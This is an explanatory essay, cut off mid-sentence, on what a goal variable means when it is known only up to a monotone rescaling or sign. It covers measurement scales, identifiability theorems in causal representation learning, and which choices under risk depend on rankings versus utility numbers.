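# What a goal variable means when it is known only up to a monotone change of scale or a sign

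## What is the difference between a ranking and a scale of value?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome that an agent might bring about, with larger numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists call a utility ordinal if only the order of the numbers counts, so that 9 against 4 means only "better". They call it cardinal if the relative sizes of the steps count as well, so that going from 4 to 9 is a bigger improvement than going from 1 to 4. For example, England's Football League gave two points for a win until 1981 and has given three since, with one point for a draw and none for a loss throughout. Both schemes rank the three results identically but differ in how much better they make a win than a draw.

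The distinction matters when inferring a goal from data. Statistical methods that reconstruct a hidden quantity from its visible effects often recover it only up to a strictly increasing change of scale, and some don't even determine which end of the scale is the top. If the hidden quantity is a temperature, a thermometer can supply the missing scale and direction. There is no equally obvious instrument for a goal variable, which is a scalar quantity that an agent pursues either as its whole objective or as one aim within it.

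Let g be the goal variable and φ any strictly increasing function, so that x < y implies φ(x) < φ(y). Replacing g with φ(g) is a monotone reparameterization. A positive affine transformation, a·g + b with a > 0, is a special case that changes only the unit and the zero point. An ordinal utility keeps its meaning under every monotone reparameterization, but a cardinal utility keeps its meaning only under positive affine ones. For convenience, Han (2014), in *A Rational Decision Maker with Ordinal Utility under Uncertainty*, identifies an ordinal utility with the set of all functions related by increasing transformations, and a cardinal utility with the smaller set related by affine transformations. Each set is an equivalence class, and a reading is a single function chosen from the class and treated as the goal.

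### Four kinds of scale

The usual terms for classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed come from psychology. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider whether human sensation can be measured. Its nineteen members still disagreed in their final report of 1940, where one of them held that a quantitative law of sensation is meaningless until someone explains what adding sensations would mean. Stevens (1946) answered in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave a scale still usable for its purpose.

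| Scale | What the numbers record | Harmless changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | same or different | any one-to-one relabelling | numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | order | any strictly increasing function | school grades |
| Interval | order and relative size of differences | a·x + b, with a > 0 | temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | order, differences and ratios | a·x, with a > 0 | length |

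Two footballers can swap shirt numbers without any loss, provided that nobody else wears either number. School grades have an order, but the grades alone don't show whether the step from "very good" to "good" in the German system equals the step from "sufficient" to "insufficient", a question Stumme, Dürrschnabel and Hanika (2023) raise in *Towards Ordinal Data Science*. Temperature differences that are equal in Celsius are also equal in Fahrenheit, but the two scales have different zeros, so neither can be used to say that one day is twice as warm as another. Length has a true zero, so a plank twice as long as another in inches is also twice as long in centimetres.

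The reason that differences fare well on an interval scale is a short piece of algebra, which Smilde, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Heterofusion*, write out. Replace every x by a·x + b and compare two differences:

((a·x₁ + b) − (a·x₂ + b)) / ((a·x₃ + b) − (a·x₄ + b)) = (x₁ − x₂) / (x₃ − x₄).

In a ratio of differences, the constant b cancels in the subtraction and the factor a cancels in the division. A curved φ does not cancel in either step, so an ordinal scale has no fixed ratios of differences.

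In Stevens's terms, ordinal utility is measured on an ordinal scale and cardinal utility on an interval scale. The name "cardinal" can mislead, because Stevens reserves "cardinal number" for counting things like eggs or pennies, which uses a ratio scale with a natural zero. Economists' cardinal utility has no natural zero or unit, so measuring it does not amount to counting portions of satisfaction.

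The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* reports that several physicists denied that a bare ordering is measurement. Among them was Norman Campbell, who thought an ordering has too little structure to justify using numbers. Stevens counted any assignment of numerals by a consistent rule as measurement. Whether we call an ordering measurement matters little here, since both camps accept that an ordering alone does not justify sums or ratios.

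### The test of meaningfulness

Numbers permit more arithmetic than the things they stand for, so measurement theorists call a statement about a scale meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation, meaning every permitted change of scale. Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, introduced the idea with two statements about the sun. A physicist told that the sun's mass is greater than a million will ask for the unit, because the truth of the claim depends on it. The same physicist will accept without asking that the sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth, since that is true in any unit.

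Temperature shows how a failure looks in practice. Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers*, take the claim that 80 degrees Fahrenheit is twice 40. Converted to Celsius, the readings are 26.67 and 4.44, and the larger is now six times the smaller. "Twice as hot" was an artefact of where Fahrenheit put his zero. Differences behave better: a fall of 11 degrees Celsius is ten per cent larger than a fall of 10, and in Fahrenheit the falls are 19.8 and 18, again ten per cent apart. (Roberts and colleagues offer a comparison of this sort, between the cooling effects of two climate policies, as one that might hold in Fahrenheit and fail in Celsius. By their own definition of an interval scale it cannot, because the shifted zero cancels.)

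Suppes gives a second example, closer to goals. Suppose a psychologist trusts test scores only as a ranking, and proposes that whoever has the higher score per year of age has the higher IQ. A seven-year-old scores 3 and a twelve-year-old scores 7, which gives 0.43 for the younger child and 0.58 for the older one. Changing the 3 to a 6 and leaving the 7 as it is preserves the ranking, but the younger child's figure rises to 0.86 and overtakes the older child's. Dividing an ordinal score by another quantity, such as age or cost, gives a comparison that anyone can reverse by relabelling the scores.

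A meaningful statement can be false. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a work on how to score search engines, uses the example that a mouse weighs more than an elephant. This claim is meaningful because it is false in every unit of weight.

The test has critics, and some of their complaints are fair. Roberts and colleagues report the psychologist Joel Michell's objection that the label "meaningless" encourages people to disregard statements that sometimes deserve attention. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson complain that users of Stevens's categories ignore both the early criticisms and decades of later work in data analysis. Stevens himself thought that, strictly speaking, ordinal data should not be averaged, but he granted that such averages often lead to fruitful results and go wrong only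 to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal.

Dzhafarov's *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis* raises the objection most relevant to goals. Any unambiguous statement that fails the invariance test can pass it if rewritten to make its scale-dependent constants explicit. "The mass of the sun is greater than a million kilograms" is such a rewrite, and it is meaningful because the kilogram is a standard unit. For a goal variable recovered only up to φ, the best available rewrite would be something like "B scores above 3 on the scale that this algorithm happened to produce". That statement is true or false, but it is partly about the algorithm. To learn about the agent, one still has to ask what would remain true if the algorithm had produced a different scale. The invariance test therefore seems right for this purpose, even if "meaningless"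 is too strong a word for statements that fail it.

### One goal on several scales

Suppose an agent can bring about three outcomes, A, B and C, and the goal variable g takes the values 1, 4 and 9 on them. Applying different functions to g gives the following readings.

| Reading | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1 | 4 | 9 | C, B, A |
| √g | 1 | 2 | 3 | C, B, A |
| ln g | 0 | 1.39 | 2.20 | C, B, A |
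| g² | 1 | 16 | 81 | C, B, A |
| −g | −1 | −4 | −9 | A, B, C |

The square root, the natural logarithm and the square all increase strictly over positive numbers, so the four increasing readings give the same ranking. They belong to one ordinal equivalence class, and data that fix g only up to a strictly increasing change of scale cannot distinguish them.

If g gives A, B and C the values 1, 4 and 9, then g, √g, ln g and g² rank them identically but belong to different cardinal classes. The steps from A to B and from B to C are 3 and 5 under g, 1 and 1 under √g, about 1.39 and 0.81 under ln g, and 15 and 65 under g². By contrast, 10g + 5 belongs to the same cardinal class as g. It gives the values 15, 45 and 95, whose steps of 30 and 50 are in the same proportion as 3 and 5. Ratios of the values themselves still have no meaning within a cardinal class, since C has nine times the value of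 A under g but five times under g + 1. Calling C "nine times as good" as A requires a true zero of value, which a cardinal utility does not supply.

The reversed reading −g has steps of −3 and −5, so it preserves the ratios of differences exactly but reverses the ranking. This is why the definition of a cardinal scale allows only *positive* affine transformations. If a method leaves the direction of g unknown, the equivalence class contains both g and −g, along with every increasing function of each. This sign ambiguity means that an observer cannot tell whether larger values of the recovered variable mean more of the goal or less.

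### Lotteries and the history of the idea

So far A, B and C have been sure things. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as an even chance of A and C. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ).

With g as the utility, the even chance of A and C has an expected utility of ½·1 + ½·9 = 5. Because the formula adds utilities, the result depends on the distances between them, so Han remarks that maximizing expected utility does not respect ordinal invariance.

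Cardinal utility also gained its modern standing through lotteries. On the usual account, which Bocconi University's *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?* describes and then questions, economists between about 1870 and 1910 treated utility as cardinally measurable. Vilfredo Pareto began a retreat to rankings around 1900. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I* and a second part the same year, built a theory of consumer demand that needs only a ranking of bundles of goods. The historian Ivan Moscati, however, argues in *How cardinal utility entered economic analysis during the Ordinal Revolution* that the cardinal notion arose in the middle of this retreat. He traces it to Pareto's question about whether people can rank *transitions*, such as the move from A to B against the move from B to C, which was discussed most actively between 1934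 and 1938. In 1944, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used preferences among gambles instead in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. If an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy a few conditions of consistency, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does, and any two such functions differ only by a positive affine transformation. They compared utility with temperature, which was once a number only up to a monotone change but acquired fixed intervals, and later an absolute zero, as physics developed.

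### Three roles of a goal variable

An agent can use g in at least three ways, and how a change of scale affects its choices depends on which one it uses.

In the simplest case, g is the whole objective and depends only on the final outcome. For a chess program that plays a single game, the final outcomes are loss, draw and win. If the program can choose the outcome directly, it chooses the one with the largest g, but if it can choose only among lotteries over outcomes, it chooses the lottery with the largest expected g.

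In other problems, g is one aim among several. Stumme and colleagues describe train connections between Hildesheim and Kassel, which a traveller may order by departure time, duration, number of changes, expected crowding or price. Each criterion gives its own ranking, and the cheapest connection may well be slow. To choose, the traveller needs a way to combine the criteria. A common one is a weighted sum such as w·g + h, where h is another aim and the weight w is the amount of h that one unit of g is worth.

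Or g may be a reward that the agent collects repeatedly. The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error on the strength of numerical feedback. A reward is the number that the program receives at one step. The return is the sum of rewards over a whole course of action, usually with a discount for delay:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

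Here γ is a discount factor, usually between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ gives later rewards less weight. With g as the reward and γ = 0.9, an agent that passes through A, B and C in that order has a return of 1 + 3.6 + 7.29 = 11.89. A football season has the same form with γ = 1. The points from each match are the rewards, and the club's total in the league table is the return.

The variable g can take the values 1, 4 and 9 whether it is the agent's entire objective, one term in a trade-off or a reward given at every step. Identifying which role it plays requires further information about the agent.

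## What does an identifiability theorem establish about a goal variable?

In causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, researchers look for a few hidden variables behind complicated data and the causal relations among them. Moran and Aragam (2026) introduce it in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* with the example of gene expression. A laboratory measures how active many genes are in each cell, and researchers hope to explain the readings by a much smaller number of biological processes that nobody measures directly.

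Let x = f(z), where x is the observation, z = (z₁, …, zₙ) lists the hidden, or latent, variables, and f is an unknown function that mixes them. Many combinations of f and z produce the same data. For example, if we replace z₁ with its cube and change f so that it first takes the cube root of that variable, x stays the same. Identifiability is the extent to which unlimited data of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, determine z.

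Some ambiguities are much worse than an unknown scale. Moran and Aragam describe linear factor analysis, a statistical method in which f multiplies the latent factors by a matrix and adds noise. If the factors are independent and normally distributed with equal variances, an observer can rotate them, rotate the matrix back to compensate, and fit the data equally well. A factor that looks like one biological process may then be a blend of two. Identifiability theorems add assumptions under which such blends no longer fit the data.

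The assumptions often leave each variable's scale undetermined. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) explains that f can absorb any invertible transformation of a single latent variable, as it absorbed the cube. The paper also proves that interventions on the latent variables do not determine the scale, because every intervention on the original variables has an equally simple counterpart on the rescaled variables that produces the same observations. Collecting more data of this kind therefore does not shrink the equivalence class.

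### How the conclusion reads

A typical theorem compares two models that both satisfy its assumptions. If the models imply the same distribution of x, then their latent variables z and ẑ satisfy

ẑᵢ = hᵢ(z_π(i)) for every i,

where π relabels the variables and each hᵢ is some invertible function. Suppose that one of the zᵢ is a goal variable g. The theorem then guarantees that one of the recovered variables is h(g), without revealing h or which variable it is.

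Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Factor Analysis and Beyond*, prove a theorem of this form for noisy data. They assume that the observed variables fall into three groups that are statistically independent among cases with the same latent values. In their example, fever, cough and muscle aches tend to occur together but may be independent among patients who have influenza. They also assume that different latent values lead to different distributions of the observed variables. With some technical conditions, these assumptions determine the latent variables jointly, up to an invertible function. To separate the latent variables, Zheng and colleagues further assume that they are independent and that each one is the only influence shared by all the variables in some observed set.

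The paper also discusses, but then drops, the assumption that some known summary of one group of observations, such as its mean or median, equals the true latent value. Under this assumption, the data determine the latent variable completely, including its order and unit. For GDP growth, one of the paper's applications, an official statistic that is right on average might satisfy this assumption. It is much harder to name a measurement of an agent's goal that is known to be right on average.

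*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the assumption of independence among the three groups. In a chest X-ray, for example, how deeply the patient breathes in may depend on the disease and affects many regions of the image, so the regions remain related even among patients in the same state of disease. If the departure from independence is small enough, and the latent variables again satisfy conditions of independence and sparse influence, each latent variable is identifiable up to an invertible, differentiable function h. For larger departures, Li and colleagues bound the distance ε between the recovered variables and the nearest h(z). With a single latent variable, two outcomes whose values of h(z) differ by less than 2ε could then appear in the wrong order.

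### From an invertible function to a ranking

Differentiability matters because it implies continuity, and a continuous one-to-one function on an interval is strictly monotone, meaning it either increases everywhere or decreases everywhere.

To prove this, take any two pairs of points in the interval, x₀ < y₀ and x₁ < y₁. Slide the first pair onto the second by setting

xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁ and yₜ = (1 − t)·y₀ + t·y₁

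and letting t run from 0 to 1. The point xₜ stays below yₜ all the way. The two points therefore never coincide, and because h is one-to-one, the difference D(t) = h(yₜ) − h(xₜ) is never zero. D is also continuous, and a continuous quantity cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero. So D has the same sign at the end as at the start. Since the two pairs were arbitrary, h either keeps the order of every pair or reverses the order of every pair.

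If h is continuous and invertible on an interval, it either preserves the ranking of outcomes or reverses it, and an observer cannot tell which. In both cases, if B lies between A and C in the goal variable, it also lies between them in the recovered variable. An observer who recovers the values 1, 4 and 9 for A, B and C can therefore conclude that B is neither the best nor the worst of the three. Ten outcomes with different values have 3,628,800 possible rankings, and knowing which outcomes lie between which others leaves only two, each the reverse of the other.

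The continuity must be either assumed or derived from other assumptions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues derive it by assuming that f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, in both the true model and any candidate. The recovered variables are then ẑ = f̂⁻¹(f(z)), which is continuous in z because it is a composition of continuous functions. Zheng and colleagues cannot argue this way, because noise makes their f impossible to invert. They conclude only that h is invertible, although their conditions on the derivatives of f suggest that they have a smooth h in mind. Li and colleagues first derive only a one-to-one correspondence, then add an assumption to make it differentiable. This comes close to assuming the differentiability they need, since it posits a map from the distributions of one group of observations to a differentiable function of z.

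### Where no ranking survives

The proof uses the interval when it slides one pair of points onto another. Suppose instead that the variable takes values only in [0,1] and [2,3], with nothing in the gap. Let h(x) = x on [0,1] and h(x) = 5 − x on [2,3]. This function is one-to-one, and it is continuous at every point where it is defined, but it keeps the order of 0 and 1 while reversing the order of 2 and 3. Even betweenness fails:

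| Outcome | A | B | C | Which lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 | B |
| h(g) | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | C |

If the variable's values fall into two separate ranges, an observer must consider eight possible orders, since either range can come first and each can run in either direction. An agent whose recorded outcomes are all near-failures or near-successes would produce such a gap between ranges. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rule out gaps by assuming that the latent variables have positive density everywhere. Assuming that h is continuous and invertible on the whole line, not just on the values that occur, would have the same effect.

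When a goal variable is discrete, requiring the invertible function to be continuous doesn't restrict how the values can be reordered. Every function on a set of isolated points is continuous, so any permutation of the values is allowed. For a chess program whose goal variable takes the values loss, draw and win, all six orders remain possible, including those that put a draw at one extreme. Identifying this variable "up to an invertible function" therefore gives only a nominal scale, which shows whether two games ended alike but not which ended better.

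Dropping continuity has the same effect on an interval. For example, a function can swap the two halves of the interval from 0 to 1 by taking x to x + ½ below the midpoint and to x − ½ above it. This function has an inverse, but it takes 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1, so the outcome that was lowest of the three is now in the middle.

Some theorems recover only blocks, groups of variables that remain mixed together. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* with an algorithm that isolates one latent variable but returns the other two as a mixture. Even if h is continuous, it need not preserve any order inside a block. Two points on a line cannot change places without meeting, but in a plane they can move around each other. A continuous invertible map of the plane can take any three distinct points to any other three, and a simple quarter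 turn replaces the ranking on one variable with the ranking on the other.

Compressing the block into one number doesn't solve this problem either. Zheng and colleagues prove that no continuous function from several dimensions to one is one-to-one, so any continuous score computed from a block gives some different states the same value. A goal defined on the block would determine which states should get the same value, but recovering the block does not.

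### Stronger guarantees

Stronger assumptions can narrow h down. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent Representation for Multivariate Time Series with Structural Dynamics* (Chang and Kim, 2026) studies hidden factors that evolve over time. It assumes that no factor influences another, and that the random shocks driving the factors follow distributions from a specified non-Gaussian family and that these distributions shift with some observed context, such as the calendar. Under these and some further conditions, it proves that the factors are identifiable up to relabelling and an affine map a·z + b, where a may be negative.

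*LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to the internal activations of large language models, which it assumes are linear combinations of hidden concepts. If a concept z contributes to the activations in proportion to its size, its cube does not, so the assumption rules out nonlinear changes of scale. The concepts are then known up to relabelling and multiplication by a non-zero constant.

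Moran and Aragam note that suitable restrictions on the loading matrix in linear factor analysis leave only the labels and signs of the factors undetermined. This result is weaker than it looks, because statisticians set each factor's variance to one by convention. The unit is therefore that factor's standard deviation in the population sampled.

| The recovered variable equals | Scale type | What stays unknown | Example |
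|---|---|---|---|
| h(g), with h any invertible function | nominal | order and spacing | any discrete variable |
| h(g), with h invertible and continuous on an interval | ordinal, direction unknown | direction and spacing | Li and colleagues |
| a·g + b, with a ≠ 0 | interval, direction unknown | direction, unit and zero | Chang and Kim |
| a·g, with a ≠ 0 | ratio, direction unknown | direction and unit | Song and colleagues |
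| g or −g | fully fixed apart from direction | direction | linear factor analysis with standardized factors |
| part of h(g, other variables), with h invertible and continuous | none for g alone | order, spacing, and which part of the block is g | Yao and colleagues |

Relabelling is possible in every row, so none of the methods determines which of its outputs is g. None determines the direction of the scale either. Reversing a scale preserves ratios of differences, so an observer with an affine guarantee can still say that the step from B to C is five-thirds the size of the step from A to B, but not whether the two steps are improvements.

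These guarantees assume unlimited data. Chang and Kim tested their method on simulated series of 200 time steps with five true factors, and the recovered factors had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true ones. A standard neural network method without the guarantee reached 0.61, and the difference was smaller than the typical variation between runs. On simulated data without dynamics, the standard method scored higher, 0.64 against 0.57. A proof that a variable is recoverable up to some class of transformations is therefore weak evidence that a particular run has recovered it.

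The usual scores for such experiments would not reveal a wrong scale either. According to Yao and colleagues, most papers report a mean correlation coefficient, which ignores the sign of each correlation. In nonlinear settings it also compares only ranks, so a recovered variable equal to −g³ would get a perfect score.

### Which quantities survive

Yao and colleagues treat a learned representation ẑ as a measurement of the latent variables z. They call the representation *causally valid* with respect to a quantity if computing that quantity from ẑ gives the same answer as computing it from z. This definition applies the invariance test for meaningful statements to statistical estimates. We can therefore call a representation valid or invalid only after specifying the quantity we want to compute from it.

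The average treatment effect is the average change in an outcome when someone intervenes to change its cause, the "treatment". Yao and colleagues point out that knowing a latent treatment or outcome only up to a nonlinear map is not enough to estimate this effect. Their worked example uses a simpler, linear change of scale. Let z₂ = a·z₁ + e, where e is noise with mean zero, so that raising z₁ by one unit raises z₂ by a on average. If the recovered variables are α₁·z₁ and α₂·z₂, the estimated effect is (α₂/α₁)·a. With a = 2, α₁ = 10 and α₂ = −1, the estimate is −0.2 instead of 2, so even a linear change of scale can give the wrong effect. A nonlinear change also distorts the averages of the outcome.

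Yao and colleagues credit this point to von Kügelgen and colleagues, who make the more general claim that, because the scale of the variables is arbitrary, "we clearly cannot predict the exact outcomes of interventions". Yao and colleagues extend this claim to average treatment effects, which the cited passage does not mention. The extension is sound because an average effect is a difference between average outcomes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also prove that one measure of how strongly one latent variable influences another is the same in every equivalent solution. This measure is based on how much the joint distribution changes when the link between the two variables is cut.

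Average treatment effects also survive if the latent variable is only a confounder, meaning a common cause of an observed treatment and an observed outcome. To remove its influence, an analyst compares treated and untreated cases that share the same value of the confounder and then averages over those values. Any one-to-one relabelling leaves the same cases together. (The method of adjustment still matters. Yao and colleagues describe adjustment by linear regression as unaffected by one-to-one transformations of the confounder, but that holds only for affine ones. A regression that is linear in w³ does not in general remove the influence of w.)

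Whether it is enough to know a goal variable up to an invertible map depends on the question. Suppose someone changes an agent's instructions and wants to know how much more of its goal the agent achieves on average. The goal variable is then a latent outcome, and knowing it up to an invertible map is not enough. If the question is whether the change makes the agent faster among cases where it achieves the same amount of its goal, the variable only sorts cases into groups, so any one-to-one version of it is enough.

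### Changing coordinates and misreading a number

A change of scale does no harm, however, if the observer also learns how the agent uses the recovered variable. Suppose A, B and C are square fields with sides of 1, 2 and 3 kilometres, and an agent values each field by its area, so g is again 1, 4 and 9. A method that recovers the side length has recovered √g. If the observer also learns that the agent squares this number to value a field, the observer can calculate g exactly.

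The same holds for any invertible h. Write u for the rule by which the agent turns the latent variable z into a value. In the new coordinates ẑ = h(z), the corresponding rule is û = u∘h⁻¹, which first undoes h and then applies u. It follows that

û(ẑ) = u(h⁻¹(h(z))) = u(z).

Every outcome keeps its value, so every choice based on those values stays the same. An observer who has both ẑ and û has only changed coordinates, like someone who converts both a thermostat's reading and its set point from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

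The mistake is to discard the rule and treat ẑ itself as the utility. Someone who took side length for the agent's utility would conclude that moving from A to B is as large an improvement as moving from B to C, but the agent's utility is area, and by area the steps are 3 and 5. An affine guarantee does not prevent this error. Side length in kilometres is an interval scale for side length, but the agent's utility is still the square of that length. Likewise, the linear assumption of Song and colleagues fixes the scale on which a concept contributes to a model's activations, but equal steps on that scale need not be equal steps in value.

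Whether an observer recovers the rule along with the variable depends on what the data contain. Besides ẑ, the theorems recover the function f̂ = f∘h⁻¹, which maps latent variables to observations. If the observations are aerial photographs of the fields, f̂ describes how a field of a given size looks from above, not how the agent values it. If the observations include the agent's choices between fields, f̂ must also reproduce those choices, so it captures part of the rule.

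### From a latent variable to a goal

The theorems concern latent variables in general, and their applications include GDP growth, lung disease, gene activity and concepts in language models. None of the theorems contains a term for an agent, a preference or a choice, so calling a recovered variable a goal requires separate evidence.

A chess program might track both its material advantage and the number of moves played. Both could be latent variables behind its internal activity, and a successful method would recover both, in no particular order, without indicating whether either is a goal. To call material advantage a goal, an observer would have to show that the program chooses moves because of their effect on it. Language models pose the same problem on a larger scale. A model may represent the age of the person it is writing to without having any goal that concerns age.

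The theorems also assume that a model of the kind they describe produced the data. If an agent follows a list of rules and has no goal variable, software built on one of these theorems will still output columns of numbers, and one column may look like a goal. Checking the assumptions first would help prevent this mistake, but Zheng and colleagues concede that most identifiability conditions in the literature are not directly testable.

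## Which choices depend only on the ranking, and which depend on the numbers?

Suppose separate evidence shows that one recovered variable is an agent's whole objective, that larger values are better, and that only the final outcome counts. An observer then knows the objective g up to a strictly increasing function φ. If the agent can pick its outcome directly, this is enough to identify the best option, because φ(g(x)) > φ(g(y)) exactly when g(x) > g(y). Every such scale therefore gives the same best option, worst option and ties.

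Adding a constraint doesn't make the choice depend on the numbers, because it removes options without changing the order of the rest. If C is ruled out, the agent chooses B on every scale. A constraint on g itself also carries over to other scales if the observer states it in terms of outcomes. If B scores 4, "g must be at least 4" can be restated as "no worse than B", which applies whatever number B receives.

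The same holds for a continuous range of options. When a shopper spends a fixed budget on amounts x and y of two goods, the best bundle is typically one where the ratio of the marginal utilities equals the ratio of the prices. On the scale φ(g), the ratio of marginal utilities is

(φ′(g)·∂g/∂x) / (φ′(g)·∂g/∂y) = (∂g/∂x) / (∂g/∂y).

The factor φ′(g) cancels, so the shopper buys the same things. This is why Hicks and Allen could build a theory of demand on rankings. The extra utility from one more pound of budget depends on φ, but the shopper doesn't need to know it to choose what to buy.

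Even against an opponent, the best choice can depend only on the ranking of outcomes. A chess program that could calculate to the end of the game would work backwards from the final positions, taking the best result for itself on its own turns and the worst on its opponent's. Finding the best and worst results takes only a ranking, so the program would choose the same moves whether a draw was worth a tenth of a win or nine tenths. Real programs can't calculate that far, so they have to weigh the chances of different results, and then the value of a draw matters.

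### One gamble on four scales

Let the agent choose between B for certain and an even chance of A or C, where g is again 1, 4 and 9.

| Reading | Utility of B | Expected utility of the gamble | Choice | Break-even probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 4 | 5 | gamble | 0.375 |
| √g | 2 | 2 | indifferent | 0.5 |
| ln g | 1.39 | 1.10 | B | 0.63 |
| g² | 16 | 41 | gamble | 0.19 |

The last column gives the probability of C at which the agent would be indifferent. If the gamble yields C with probability p and A otherwise, indifference requires

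p·u(C) + (1 − p)·u(A) = u(B), and so p = (u(B) − u(A)) / (u(C) − u(A)).

The agent takes the gamble whenever the chance of C exceeds p, which is 3/8 for g. Because p is a ratio of differences, only a curved φ can change it.

The Football League's rule change illustrates the role of p in a single match. Suppose a manager wants to maximize expected points and can either settle for a draw or attack, which leads to a win or a loss. Attacking is the better choice if the chance of winning exceeds 1/2 when a win earns two points, or 1/3 when it earns three.

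Given only the ranking, the break-even probability p can be any number strictly between 0 and 1. For any such p, we can define φ by φ(1) = 0, φ(4) = p and φ(9) = 1, with straight lines joining these points and continuing beyond the ends. This φ is strictly increasing and gives this p. With n outcomes of different value, the observer can choose the zero and unit so that the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. Each of the other n − 2 outcomes then has its own break-even probability, and the ranking fixes only the order of these probabilities. A chess program therefore has one free number, the value of a draw, and an agent with ten ranked outcomes has eight.

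A curved φ can reverse a choice between lotteries if it is applied to the outcomes before averaging, but not if it is applied to the finished averages, since any increasing function keeps 5 above 4. Suppose the variable recovered from a chess program is the program's own estimate of how good each risky move is, with the chances already averaged in. Its ranking then determines which move the program prefers. If the variable is instead the value of the final results, its ranking doesn't determine the choice among risky moves.

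### Why only a new unit and zero are safe

If φ is positive affine, so that φ(u) = a·u + b with a > 0, it preserves every comparison of expected utilities, because the expected value of a·u + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. Any other φ changes at least one of these comparisons.

To prove this, let v = φ(u), and suppose that v ranks every lottery as u does. Take two outcomes A and C with u(A) < u(C), and any outcome X between them. Under u, the agent is indifferent between X and a lottery that gives C with probability

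p = (u(X) − u(A)) / (u(C) − u(A))

and A otherwise. By assumption it is also indifferent under v, so

v(X) = v(A) + p·(v(C) − v(A)) = v(A) + a·(u(X) − u(A)), where a = (v(C) − v(A)) / (u(C) − u(A)).

This is a·u(X) + b with b = v(A) − a·u(A). Since φ is increasing, a is positive. If an outcome lies outside the range from A to C, we can widen the range to include it and repeat the argument. The new line also passes through the points for A and C, so it is the same line.

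The proof assumes that the agent faces every lottery, including one with exactly the right p. With fewer lotteries, more scales predict the same choices. If the agent only ever chooses between B and an even chance of A or C, every scale with a break-even probability above 1/2 predicts the same choice as ln g.

### Attitudes to risk

When outcomes are amounts of something, such as money, economists describe attitudes to risk through the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as a given lottery. A risk-neutral agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at $50, and a risk-averse agent values it at less because of the curvature of u. Han points to Jensen's inequality, which implies that if φ curves upwards, the average of φ over the possible results of a lottery exceeds φ of their average. So if an agent finds a sure outcome and a lottery equally good on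 the old scale, changing the scale by φ makes the agent prefer the lottery if φ curves upwards and the sure outcome if it curves downwards.

The standard local measure of risk aversion is −u″/u′, named after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. To see how φ changes it, differentiate v(x) = φ(u(x)) twice:

v′ = φ′(u)·u′ and v″ = φ″(u)·(u′)² + φ′(u)·u″.

Dividing and changing the sign gives

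−v″/v′ = −u″/u′ − (φ″(u)/φ′(u))·u′.

The last term is zero everywhere only if φ″ is zero, which means φ is affine. A φ that curves downwards has a negative φ″ and makes the agent more risk-averse. If u(x) = x, for example, taking logarithms raises the measure from 0 to 1/x. A suitable φ can turn any smooth increasing utility for money into any other, so we can't infer anything about an agent's attitude to risk from the fact that it prefers more money to less.

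Starting from u(x) = x, let φ(u) = −e^(−αu) with α > 0. Then φ″/φ′ = −α, so the measure equals α at every level of wealth, which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) works through the case α = 0.01 per dollar with an even chance of $100 or nothing. The average of e^(−0.01x) is 0.684, and −100·ln(0.684) is about 38, so the agent prefers a sure $39 to the gamble but prefers the gamble to a sure $37.

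Background wealth doesn't affect the decisions of an agent with utility −e^(−αx). Adding k dollars to every outcome gives −e^(−α(x+k)) = e^(−αk)·(−e^(−αx)), which multiplies the utility by a positive constant. The affine proof shows that this leaves the agent's choices unchanged. An agent with logarithmic utility, by contrast, takes more risks as it gets richer.

In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, the curvature of the utility function describes only the agent's choices between gambles. If going from $10 to $11 adds more utility than going from $1,000 to $1,001, the agent prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001. It does not follow that the agent will work less hard for another dollar when it is rich.

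### Lotteries that every reading ranks alike

Some choices under risk survive every φ. One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it offers at least as high a probability of doing that well or better, and a higher probability for at least one outcome. Here is an example with A, B and C:

| | A | B | C | Chance of B or better | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
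| Lottery L | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Lottery M | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

L dominates M. Their expected utilities are 5.9 and 4.6 under g, 2.3 and 2.0 under √g, 1.51 and 1.21 under ln g, and 45.5 and 31.0 under g². To see why no increasing scale can disagree, write the expected utility as

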